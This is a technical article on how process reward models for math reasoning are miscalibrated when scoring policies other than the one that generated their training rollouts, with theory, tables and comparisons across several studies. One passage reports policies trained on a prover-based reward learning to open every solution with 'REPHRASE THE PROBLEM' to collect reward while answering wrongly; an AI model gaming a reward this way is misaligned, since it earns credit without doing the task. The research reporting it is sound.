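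The completion gap is positive when the completer is more likely than the policy to finish the prefix correctly, and negative when it is less likely. Qiao and colleagues tested the positive case by comparing the scores of a PRM built on an 8-billion-parameter model with the success rate of a weaker 2-billion-parameter model over 16 rollouts per prefix. The scores were too high on average. On UniGeo, a geometry dataset in the PRM's training mix, the prefixes came from the existing validation data, so the main change was the model that completed them. The overestimation was larger on MathVision, but some of the extra error could be fitting error, because the problems were unfamiliar and the weak model also wrote the prefixes.

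### Where the completion gap comes from

A result from reinforcement learning theory, which Setlur and colleagues use in their proofs, traces the gap to individual steps. Define the advantage of a step $a$ as the change it makes to the completer's success probability:

$$A^\mu(x, a) = V^\mu(x \text{ followed by } a) - V^\mu(x).$$

Now let the policy finish the solution from $x$ and add up the advantages of all the steps it writes. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the final outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) minus $V^\mu(x)$. Averaged over many rollouts from the policy, the outcome is $V^\pi(x)$, so

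$$V^\mu(x) - V^\pi(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_h A^\mu(x_h, a_h)\Bigr].$$

For example, suppose a solution will be correct if and only if its next step contains a key idea, whichever model finishes it. The completer finds the idea 30 per cent of the time and the policy 10 per cent. Finding it raises the completer's success probability from 0.30 to 1, an advantage of 0.70, and missing it lowers that probability to 0, an advantage of −0.30. The policy's average advantage is therefore 0.1 × 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.30 = −0.20, which equals the difference between the two models' success probabilities, 0.10 − 0.30.

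The gap therefore comes entirely from steps that the policy hasn't written yet. Once a solution has a final answer, it is right or wrong whoever wrote it, so the gap is zero. If the policy's steps lower the score on average, the gap is largest at the start and shrinks with each step. The gap matters more for beam search, which scores unfinished solutions, than for best-of-N using the last step's score. It matters most for decisions made before the policy has written anything.

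### When the theory predicts underestimation

A PRM underestimates success when the completion gap is negative and outweighs the other two errors. With soft labels and a good fit, this should happen whenever the policy is stronger than the completer. If the policy in the example succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 10, the soft-label PRM's score of 0.33 would be 0.27 too low.

The hard-label PRM's score of 0.95 would still be 0.35 too high. A well-fitted PRM of this kind underestimates the policy's chance of success only when that chance is higher than the completer's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. This is most likely on questions that the completer almost never solves. If the completer's success probability is 0.01, the average hard label is 0.08, which is 0.42 too low for a policy that succeeds half the time.

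A PRM that has learned judge-filtered labels perfectly outputs 1 after correct steps, so it can't underestimate the policy's chance of success there. After wrong steps it outputs 0, which is too low for any policy that can recover from the mistake.

The right correction depends on whether the score is too high or too low. Qiao and colleagues reduce overestimation by combining several scores for each prefix and giving extra weight to the lower ones, which can only lower the result. This suits a policy weaker than the completer, but it could make an underestimate worse for a stronger policy.

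### Why one score cannot be right for two policies

Suppose two policies have success probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 from the same prefix. A PRM gives the prefix the same score for both policies, so it must be wrong for at least one. A score of 0.20 makes the larger error as small as possible, but is still off by 0.10 for each policy. In general, the larger error is at least half the difference between the two success probabilities.

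The score is therefore wrong at that prefix, but calibration concerns only averages, so errors at different prefixes could cancel. For example, one policy might succeed 80 per cent of the time from prefix A and 20 per cent from prefix B, while another succeeds 20 per cent of the time from A and 80 per cent from B. If the two prefixes are equally common, a PRM that scores both 0.50 is calibrated for both policies.

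The cancellation can't work if one policy does better overall on the same collection of prefixes. When a PRM is calibrated for a policy, its average score equals the policy's average success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(x)].$$

A PRM whose only input is the prefix gives that prefix the same score whichever policy completes it. Its average score on a fixed collection of prefixes is therefore also the same for every policy. If two policies have different average success rates on that collection, the PRM's average score can't match both, so the PRM is miscalibrated for at least one of them. No change to its architecture or training can fix this while the prefix is its only input.

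A PRM that scores a benchmark question before any solution steps are written gives it the same score for every policy. In experiments by Park and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B answered 22.6 per cent of the MATH500 questions correctly at the first attempt, and Qwen-2.5-7B answered 79.9 per cent. A PRM's average signed errors for these two policies on the bare questions must therefore differ by about 57 percentage points, whatever its average score.

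In the same experiments, the researchers used the PRM's score on each question alone to decide how many solutions to sample, up to 64. With the original scores, all six policies got the same average number of solutions, about one per question.

### Can the prefix reveal who wrote it?

One objection is that once the policy has written part of a prefix, a PRM might be able to infer from the text which policy wrote it and adjust its score. Weak models make more mistakes, and different models write differently.

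In principle it could, given the right training data. Suppose developers collect prefixes from several policies and label each one with soft labels from its own author's rollouts. A PRM that learns this data perfectly gives the score

$$f^*(x) = \sum_i \Pr(\pi_i \text{ wrote } x \mid x)\, V^{\pi_i}(x).$$

If the text shows for certain which policy wrote the prefix, the score equals that policy's success probability. Suppose instead that the text makes it 90 per cent likely that the stronger of the two policies, with success probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, wrote the prefix. The score is then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28, which is close to the stronger policy's success probability but 0.18 too high whenever the weaker policy wrote the prefix.

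This helps most with policies that were in the training data and write distinctively. Neither Math-Shepherd's data, with its single completer, nor the Qwen team's judge-filtered data has the right form. A PRM can also lower its score for mistakes already in the text without identifying the author, but this doesn't show how many more mistakes the policy will make.

The clues to a policy's ability are weakest early in a solution, when the completion gap tends to be largest. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which infers a policy's ability from the text of its responses, may not distinguish policies whose responses begin similarly. Before the policy has written anything, there are no clues, so the best available score is an average over the policies in the training data.

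Their solution, V0, takes the missing input as a list of questions the policy has already attempted, marked right or wrong, and predicts whether the policy will solve a new one. In tests during the reinforcement learning of three language models, V0's mean squared calibration error was 0.072, 0.098 and 0.099, against 0.113, 0.098 and 0.140 for a conventional value model. V0 only handles bare questions, so it can't replace a PRM in the middle of a solution.

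A model that sees the policy's record can reduce its training loss by judging how strong the policy is and ignoring the question, whereas a PRM's mistake is to ignore the policy. To counter this, the team also trained V0 to rank questions that the same policy had got right above those it had got wrong.

The success probability also depends on which model finishes the solution and under what settings, so knowing which model wrote the prefix is not enough. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a prefix in principle has only one continuation and its success probability is 0 or 1. At a higher temperature, the probability can be anything in between. Liu, Gao and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for single answers and 0.7 for search, so each of their language models had at least two value functions.

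Length limits and prompts can also create a completion gap, even when the model stays the same. If a policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time with unlimited space, and a token limit cuts off 30 per cent of those successful solutions, its success probability falls to 42 per cent. A prompt that asks for a short answer could lower it too, if the policy needs the extra steps.

### Using another policy's success on purpose

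A score based on another policy can still be useful for search. Setlur and colleagues recommend it, and call the other policy a prover. They score a step $a$ by adding two quantities: the base policy's own chance of success after the step, and the change that the step makes to the prover's chance. Writing $\mu$ now for the prover,

$$\text{score} = V^\pi(x \text{ followed by } a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(x, a),$$

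where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The sum isn't a probability. If the base policy's chance is 0.95, the prover's chance rises by 0.30 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the score is 1.10.

A prover is useful because a weak base policy's own success rates differ little between good and bad steps, but a very strong prover's rates also differ little. Suppose the base policy succeeds with probability 0.20 after one step and 0.10 after another, a difference of 0.10. With a perfect checker, a best-of-4 prover succeeds with probability 0.59 and 0.34, a difference of 0.25. For a best-of-32 prover, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.966, a difference of only 0.03.

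Their experiments with Gemma models fit this account. For a base policy with 2 billion parameters, best-of-4 was a better prover than either best-of-2 or best-of-32. When they used the 2B, 9B and 27B models as provers for each other, the 9B model worked best for the 2B policy and the 27B model for the 9B policy. For the 27B policy, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself. Beam search with these combined scores was over 8 per cent more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model.

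These provers' success rates would be poor forecasts of the base policy's success. Where the base policy has a 0.10 chance of succeeding, a best-of-4 prover has a 0.34 chance, and a weaker model's success rate would often be too low. Neither problem rules out a prover, because it is used to distinguish between the steps that the base policy proposes. The theory requires the prover's advantages to vary enough across those steps and not to conflict too strongly with the base policy's advantages.

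When the researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning and based the reward on the prover's success probability instead of the change in it (the advantage), the policies learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often got the answer wrong. One policy, asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, restated the question, wrote down the correct formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The restatement earned a high reward because a strong prover can usually solve the problem from there, even though the policy being trained couldn't. Under the advantage, the restatement earns a reward of about zero, because the prover was just as likely to succeed before it.

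## How large the inflation is across model sizes and problem difficulty

Park and colleagues published the main measurement of off-the-shelf PRMs in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. For the PRM they studied most closely, the average overestimate ranged from about 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the policy and the problems. They write in the abstract that PRMs overestimate particularly when smaller language models complete the reasoning. Their results support this on moderately hard problems, but on very hard ones the smallest policy's scores are the least inflated.

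### The measurement

They tested six policies. Two are Llama models from Meta, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two are Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5 and 7 billion. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model R1, so these two tend to write long solutions. The problems were 500 test questions from MATH (MATH500) and 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder exam for high-school students.

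Each policy wrote eight solutions to every question at a temperature of 0.7, then produced eight rollouts from every prefix. A typical solution had 20 or more steps, so MATH500 alone would have taken roughly 640,000 rollouts per policy. AIME's thousands of prefixes came from only 60 questions, so small differences between policies on AIME mean little.

Most of the signed errors are positive, which means the PRM overestimated. On AIME, the histogram of these errors also has a peak near +1, from prefixes that the PRM scored close to 1 but where the policy failed in all or nearly all of its rollouts.

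The main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, chosen because it was the best small open PRM on the PRMBench benchmark. Accuracy in the table is the policy's success rate on a single attempt.

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 Brier | MATH500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME Brier | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.226 | 0.241 | 0.279 | 0.004 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.466 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.027 | 0.227 | 0.284 |
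| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.697 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.330 | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.289 | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.673 | 0.161 | 0.131 | 0.078 | 0.385 | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.756 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 0.414 | 0.508 |

Almost all of the error on AIME is overestimation. The positive Brier score, which ignores underestimates, makes up at least 96 per cent of the Brier score for every policy. On MATH500 it makes up 84 to 92 per cent for the four ordinary models. It makes up only about 71 per cent for the two R1 models, so the PRM also gives them a fair number of scores that are too low. One possible reason is that it marks down wrong steps that these models later correct.

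Sampling noise explains little of this. With eight rollouts, noise adds an average of $p(1-p)/8$ to the squared error, which is at most 0.031. That could be a noticeable part of the 0.101 for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, but it is small next to the AIME figures. ECE is even less sensitive to this noise.

### On MATH500, accuracy predicts the inflation better than size

The smallest policy has the highest ECE on MATH500, but size is a poor guide to the rest. Llama-3.1-8B has a higher ECE than Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model less than a fifth of its size. It is also much less accurate, and accuracy predicts the order almost perfectly. A straight line through the six points,

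$$\text{ECE} \approx 0.37 - 0.33 \times \text{accuracy},$$

comes within 0.024 of every policy. Six points are few, but the fit is close.

Scores can't exceed 1, so the average overestimate is limited by how often the policy succeeds. The limit is 0.20 for a policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 0.77 for one that succeeds 23 per cent of the time. The six ECEs on MATH500 are all between 36 and 51 per cent of their limits, so differences in the limits account for most of the differences in ECE.

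The slope of the line also indicates how much the PRM adjusts its scores based on the solution text. If the PRM gave every policy the same average score, each 10-point drop in accuracy would add 10 points of overestimation. The actual increase is about 3 points, so the PRM evidently gives lower scores to the worse solutions that weaker policies write, but lowers them by only roughly two-thirds of the necessary amount.

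A process reward model can greatly overestimate a policy's chance of success before the policy has written anything. In a sampling experiment, Park and colleagues scored bare questions and allowed a single solution only if the score was at least 0.99. The average budget was 1.04 solutions on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME, so at least 96 per cent of the MATH500 questions and 75 per cent of the AIME questions must have scored 0.99 or more. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4 per cent of AIME attempts, so most of its AIME scores are too high by nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

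Although the PRM was built from Qwen models and trained on Qwen solutions, it is not consistently better calibrated on Qwen policies once accuracy is taken into account. On MATH500, ECE is lower for the two Qwen2.5 models than for the two ordinary Llama models, but the Qwen models are also more accurate, which leaves less room for error. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B both sit slightly above the line, and the other four models sit slightly below it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and R1-Llama-8B are the closest in accuracy, and the Qwen model has the higher ECE, although the two also differ in how they write.

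### Why the order changes on AIME

The two ordinary Llama models have the most inflated scores on MATH500 but the least inflated on AIME, where the two R1 models have the most inflated scores. On AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 model still has a higher ECE than the larger one, but the smaller Llama model now has a lower ECE than the larger one. Llama-3.2-1B is the only policy whose ECE is lower on AIME than on MATH500.

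All six policies fail at least 86 per cent of the time, so they have nearly the same room for overestimation, and differences in that room can't explain this order. Their average ECE is 0.38, close to the 0.34 that the MATH500 line would predict from their accuracy. But individual policies are far from the line, with Llama-3.2-1B 0.13 below it and R1-Qwen-7B 0.19 above it.

The scores differ. If the PRM overestimates in every bin, ECE equals the average score minus the average success rate, so adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of the average score. The estimate is rough because the PRM may underestimate in a few bins and because long solutions contribute more prefixes.

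| Policy | Approximate average score, MATH500 | Approximate average score, AIME | Fall in score | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

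For the Llama models, the score falls about as much as the accuracy. Their attempts at AIME problems probably contain mistakes that the PRM can detect. For R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy falls by 61 points and the score by only 22. The PRM apparently still rates the individual steps in this model's failed solutions as sound.

The average overestimate on AIME is lower for weak policies, but a high score is not necessarily more trustworthy when a weak policy gets it. Qiao and colleagues also use an average calibration error, which uses the same gaps as ECE but weights every bin equally, and Park's team appears to report the same measure. On AIME, this error falls from 0.49 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.36 and 0.37 for the R1 models, while ECE rises.

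An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a weak policy never succeeds, and the PRM scores 90 of its prefixes at 0.1 and the other ten at 0.9. ECE is 0.18, but the equally weighted error is 0.50. Suppose a stronger policy has ten prefixes scored 0.1, which never succeed, and 90 scored 0.9, which succeed 40 per cent of the time. Its ECE is 0.46 and its equally weighted error is 0.30. The weak policy has the lower ECE because it rarely gets a score of 0.9, even though that score overstates its success rate by more.

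The paper's equally weighted figures for MATH500 don't help check this because they are identical to its ECE values for all six policies, which may be a copying error.

### The R1 models' low accuracy

R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B were designed for problems like those on AIME, so accuracies of 14 and 8 per cent are surprisingly low. On the 2024 exam alone, Park and colleagues measured 13.5 and 6.6 per cent, whereas DeepSeek reported 55.5 and 50.4 per cent when it released the models in January 2025. The shortfall is smaller on MATH500, where Park and colleagues measured 75.6 and 67.3 per cent and DeepSeek reported 92.8 and 89.1 per cent.

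Temperature is an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek used 0.6 and Park's team used 0.7. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per solution. The R1 models often need many thousands of tokens to reach an answer, so a tighter limit would cut off solutions that were going well. Park's team also used one prompt template for all six policies, which may not have suited the R1 models.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found low accuracy for these models in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. They took 32 solutions per question from each of several policies and chose the most common answer. On questions from MATH's training set, this gave 51.9 per cent accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 67.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 54.1 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

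The setup could account for most of the R1 models' inflation on AIME. If R1-Qwen-7B had succeeded at the rate DeepSeek reported and its average score had stayed at about 0.65, the overestimate would have been about 0.1 instead of 0.5. For R1-Llama-8B, it would have been about 0.05. These are loose estimates, since longer solutions would have received different scores and DeepSeek's figures cover only the 2024 exam. The scores would still be badly inflated for anyone using the experiment's settings, because the probability of success depends on those settings. But the highest ECE in the table, 0.508, is weak evidence that PRMs are generally worst calibrated on long reasoning.

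The R1 models don't fully explain the change in order. Without them, the two Llama models still have the lowest ECEs on AIME and the highest on MATH500.

### A second analysis finds larger errors

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses the same policies and PRMs as Park's team, which also included Greenewald, and the data that team released. Before any refitting, its errors for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as those Park's team reported. ECE is 0.440, compared with 0.279, for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, and 0.770, compared with 0.508, for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME.

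Neither paper explains the difference. Ma and colleagues sorted scores into 12 bins, and a different number of bins can change ECE. But the Brier score, which uses no bins, also differs (0.352 against 0.241 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500).

The two papers used partly different questions. The figures that Ma and colleagues label MATH500 come from the full calibration dataset, which Park's team built from 500 questions in MATH's training set. Park's figures are for the MATH500 test questions. A PRM might well be more overconfident on training questions, but that can't explain the gap between the papers on AIME, which is at least as large.

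Ma's team counts 90 AIME problems and Park's team counts 60. AIME has 30 questions a year, so 60 is correct for two years, and the extra 30 might come from counting the 2025 questions twice. That wouldn't explain why the Brier score for Llama-3.2-1B rises from 0.194 to 0.449, because counting some prefixes twice can at most double the score.

The same policy, Llama-3.2-1B, almost never solves an AIME problem, so its measured success rate is close to zero in any version of the data, and ECE nearly equals the PRM's average score. That average is about 0.24 in one paper and 0.58 in the other. Either the PRM produced different scores or the two teams averaged over different prefixes. Ma and colleagues describe their Brier score as a mean over pairs of problems and responses. If each response counts equally, long failed solutions with many low-scoring steps have less influence, and the average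 score rises. They also had to run the PRMs to get their internal activations, and formatting the text differently could have changed the scores.

The comparisons between policies are more reliable than the absolute figures. On MATH500, the two papers rank the six policies in the same order. On AIME, both find the highest errors for the R1 models, and both find that the smaller model has the higher error in the Qwen2.5 pair but the lower error in the Llama pair. They disagree about how Llama-3.2-1B's error changes between the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues find that its ECE rises from 0.440 on MATH500 to 0.575 on AIME, so in their analysis every policy's scores are more inflated on the harder problems.

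### The other two process reward models

Both teams also tested ReasonEval-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM. The ECEs below, all without refitting, come from Ma and colleagues, so they can be compared with each other but not with those in the first table.

| Policy | Qwen PRM, MATH500 | ReasonEval, MATH500 | Math-Shepherd, MATH500 | Qwen PRM, AIME | ReasonEval, AIME | Math-Shepherd, AIME |
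|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.342 | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.388 | 0.357 | 0.246 | 0.617 | 0.602 | 0.371 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.134 | 0.684 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.171 | 0.098 | 0.035 | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.453 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.116 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.220 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.142 | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.220 |

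ReasonEval's errors are close to the Qwen PRM's, especially on AIME. Park and colleagues, however, judged ReasonEval to be fairly well calibrated before refitting. The disagreement is unexplained, so it is hard to say which analysis is right.

If Ma's figures are right, ReasonEval is about as overconfident as the Qwen PRM, and its errors vary across policies in much the same way. ReasonEval learned from human labels, with no completer's success rate in its training data, so a strong completer would not be necessary for this pattern. Both PRMs learned mainly to judge whether steps are correct, so they can give a run of valid steps a high score even when the policy has little chance of finishing.

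Math-Shepherd is the oldest of the three and has the lowest ECE in all 12 comparisons. It was trained on inflated hard labels, but its completer, LLemma-7B, is much weaker than the Qwen models. On a problem that LLemma-7B almost never solves, even hard labels would mostly be 0, so lower scores on AIME are expected.

On AIME, the R1 models have the lowest ECEs with Math-Shepherd but the highest with the other two PRMs. On MATH500, underestimation accounts for 63 per cent of Math-Shepherd's squared error on R1-Llama-8B and 69 per cent on R1-Qwen-7B, which shows that long, fluent reasoning doesn't always get a high score.

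These low scores have at least two possible explanations. Both R1 models are probably stronger than LLemma-7B, which would make the completion gap negative. Also, Math-Shepherd was trained on short solutions by older models and may score long ones inaccurately. The measurements are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### How much of the inflation comes from changing the policy

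On their project page, Park and colleagues attribute the inflation to a mismatch in ability, such as when a PRM trained on a 72-billion-parameter model scores a 1-billion-parameter one. This explanation fits the MATH500 results, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the 72-billion-parameter model wasn't one of the policies.

One of the six policies is close to a control. In the main text of the paper, the policy listed as Qwen-2.5-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was among the models that wrote and completed the Qwen PRM's training solutions. (An appendix calls it Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model.) If the main text is right, the PRM was scoring a model that helped produce its training data. This policy has the lowest ECE of the six on MATH500, 0.098, but its ECE on AIME is still 0.355. Some completion gap could remain, because the 72-billion-parameter model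 supplied part of the data, but a change of policy is unlikely to be the main reason this policy's scores are so inflated on hard problems.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B support the same conclusion. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeds 8.9 per cent of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 0.4 per cent, so the completion gap between them at the start of a problem averages only about 0.08, against an ECE of 0.236. On MATH500 the gap is 0.57, so a difference in ability can inflate the scores much more. This would also explain why Llama-3.2-1B's ECE is higher on MATH500, the easier benchmark, in Park's figures. On AIME the 7-billion-parameter completer usually fails too, so the inflation must come mostly from the labels or from errors in fitting them. The gap to the 72-billion-parameter completer would be larger, but neither team measured it.

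The design can't separate the possible causes more firmly. Each policy completed only its own prefixes, so a difference between two policies combines how they write with how well they complete solutions. The three PRMs differ in generator, label type and underlying language model all at once, and one of them has no completer. The policies date from 2024 and January 2025 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't cover how these older PRMs score current frontier models.

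Kuang and colleagues crossed many more combinations, with five policies and seven PRMs. The PRMs included Math-Shepherd, both RLHFlow models, two Skywork models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Their aim was to combine many finished solutions to one question by a weighted vote, and their main results are accuracies. But the weights contain information about calibration. In their derivation, the best weight for a solution with score $s$ is

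$$w(s) = \log\frac{\Pr(s \mid \text{correct})}{\Pr(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the policy's accuracy on the question and $m$ is the number of different answers it gave. By Bayes' rule, this equals the log odds that a solution with that score is correct, plus $\log(m-1)$. The weight is zero at the score where the chance of being correct is $1/m$. With four different answers, for example, that is 25 per cent.

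The score at which the tuned weight crossed zero differed between policies. Differences in how many distinct answers the policies give could account for some of this variation. Any remaining variation would mean that the same score corresponded to a different chance of being correct depending on which policy wrote the solution. The completion gap can't explain this, because the solutions were already finished.

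Scores for finished answers can stay calibrated on a new policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge model on answers from four language models, froze it, and then used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. On 25,600 of the new model's answers, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. That is lower than any ECE Park's team measured for the unrefitted Qwen PRM, but the judge had an easier task because it never had to predict how a policy would finish an incomplete solution.

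## Whether process reward models can still rank the reasoning of unfamiliar models

Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of a PRM's scores, so inflated scores do no harm there if all the candidates are inflated equally. For example, if the PRM overestimates every attempt at a question by 0.4 because the question is hard, the best attempt still ranks first. But a change of policy can also affect some candidates' scores more than others, which can change their order.

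### How a change of policy can reverse the order

A process reward model trained on rollouts ranks partial solutions by how likely the model that generated the rollouts is to complete them correctly. This ranking is right for another model only if that model is also more likely to succeed from the higher-ranked partial solutions, which may not be the case.

| Prefix | Completer's success probability | Policy's success probability |
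|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A PRM that has learned soft labels perfectly scores partial solution A at 0.95 and partial solution B at 0.85. If beam search can keep only one, it keeps A, and the policy then succeeds 20 per cent of the time instead of the 60 per cent it would achieve from B. This could happen if A leads to a short solution that depends on a trick the completer nearly always finds but the policy usually misses, while B leads to a long but routine calculation.

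Refitting the scores with a function that preserves their order would still rank A higher. With hard labels from eight rollouts, both prefixes have average labels above 0.999999, so tiny fitting errors would determine which one the search keeps.

Ranking finished solutions by the last step's score is safer, because the completion gap is zero at that step. If the system ranks them by their lowest step score instead, a forecast from an earlier step can determine the ranking. Suppose a strong policy solves a problem by a difficult route from which the completer would rarely have reached the right answer. If one early step scores 0.1 as a result, the whole solution scores 0.1 and ranks below a wrong solution whose lowest score is 0.6.

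Counting such reversals would require rollouts from two models on the same pairs of prefixes. The experiments below instead measured the accuracy of final answers, which also depends on how well the PRM detects mistakes and how often the policy produces a correct answer at all.

### Comparisons with majority voting

Majority voting, which samples several solutions and returns the most common answer, is a natural baseline because it needs no PRM. In February 2025, Liu, Gao and colleagues compared it with search guided by seven PRMs, using up to 256 samples per question. Their policies included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

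The table lists their MATH500 findings alongside each PRM's score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a PRM finds the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench scores come from *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and combine accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on error-free ones.

| PRM | ProcessBench score | Search with Llama-3.1-8B | Search with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
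| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | Improves with more samples | Improves with more samples |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | Improves with more samples | Improves with more samples |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | Improves with more samples | Improves with more samples |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | Improves with more samples | Poor |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | Poor, even below majority voting | Poor |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | Poor, even below majority voting | Poor |
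| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | Poor, even below majority voting | Poor |

On AIME 2024, larger budgets made it much more likely that at least one sample was correct, but accuracy after search rose only moderately. The policies produced correct answers that the PRMs failed to select.

Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise poorly across policies. They argue that an on-policy PRM gives more accurate scores than an offline one, and cite the example of Snell and colleagues (2024), who trained a PRM on their own policy's responses. Liu, Gao and colleagues didn't train an on-policy PRM for either of their policies, because doing so for every policy would take too much compute, so their comparison can't show how much better an on-policy PRM would have done.

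A simpler explanation, that some PRMs are worse at finding errors, fits the table at least as well. The three PRMs that lost to majority voting are also the three worst at finding errors on ProcessBench. The Qwen PRMs worked well with Llama-3.1-8B, which generated none of their training data, while the RLHFlow PRMs did badly with it even though they were built from it. Liu's team also found that, across all the PRMs, those with higher ProcessBench scores tended to give better search results.

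They also suggest that the language model underlying a PRM affects how well it generalises, but among three PRMs in Zhao's ProcessBench results, the training data made a much larger difference. A PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 56.5 when trained on the human labels in PRM800K and 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's data. The original Math-Shepherd PRM, built on a Mistral model, scores 31.5, so changing the underlying model made almost no difference.

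With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search. Liu's team attributes this to unfamiliar text, since a PRM that misjudges each step can lead the search into a dead end. But a PRM that was bad at judging steps from any model would also mislead the search.

Their examples do suggest one way unfamiliar writing could disturb a ranking. In a puzzle about bags of gold coins, two correct solutions both reach 203. One ends with a 31-token step that scores 0.68, while the other puts the last part of the calculation into a single 283-token step that scores 0.12. They attribute the difference to the PRM's bias towards certain step lengths. Such a bias could change the ranking when candidates differ in step length, but if every candidate from a policy had equally long steps, it would lower all the scores together and do little harm.

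The PRMs also made this kind of mistake on MATH problems, which they were trained on. Unfamiliar problems therefore can't be the whole explanation, though unfamiliar solutions to familiar problems could be.

### Training data from a different model

PRM-BAS (Hu and colleagues, April 2025), which studied image-and-text reasoning, came closer to a controlled test. Half of its training data came from Qwen2-VL-7B and half from that model's successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hu and colleagues trained one PRM on each half and a third on both, then used all three to guide Qwen2-VL-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

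| PRM's training data | MathVista | MathVision | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B only | 67.2 | 22.8 | 86.0 | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B only | 65.2 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 70.4 | 61.1 |
| Both | 67.2 | 23.4 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 62.4 |

Hu's team calls the matched PRM significantly better and names the problem the "Policy-Dependent Issue". But its average advantage is 1.2 points, and the mismatched PRM did better on MathVision. They report no error bars or repeated training runs. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 67 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing the PRMs on the same questions cancels some of that noise, but the paper doesn't give enough information to say how much.

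Without a PRM, Qwen2-VL-7B averages 53.8 on these four benchmarks. The matched PRM adds 8.5 points and the mismatched one adds 7.3, so about 86 per cent of the benefit remained after the change of data source. However, this was an easy change because the two models are successive versions from the same developer. The result is weak evidence about moving from Qwen to an unrelated model.

### Gains on models absent from the training data

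Hu and colleagues also used the PRM trained on both halves to guide four policies that had contributed no training data, and all four improved. The two InternVL models, which come from a different developer, gained less than Qwen models of similar accuracy.

Raw gains can be misleading because weaker policies have more room to improve, so the last column below divides each gain by the policy's original error rate. The averages for the two training policies use the same four benchmarks as those for the other policies.

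| Policy | In training data | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with PRM | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 53.8 | 62.4 | 8.6 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 62.0 | 66.4 | 4.4 | 12% |
| Qwen2VL-2B | No | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | No | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 | 14% |
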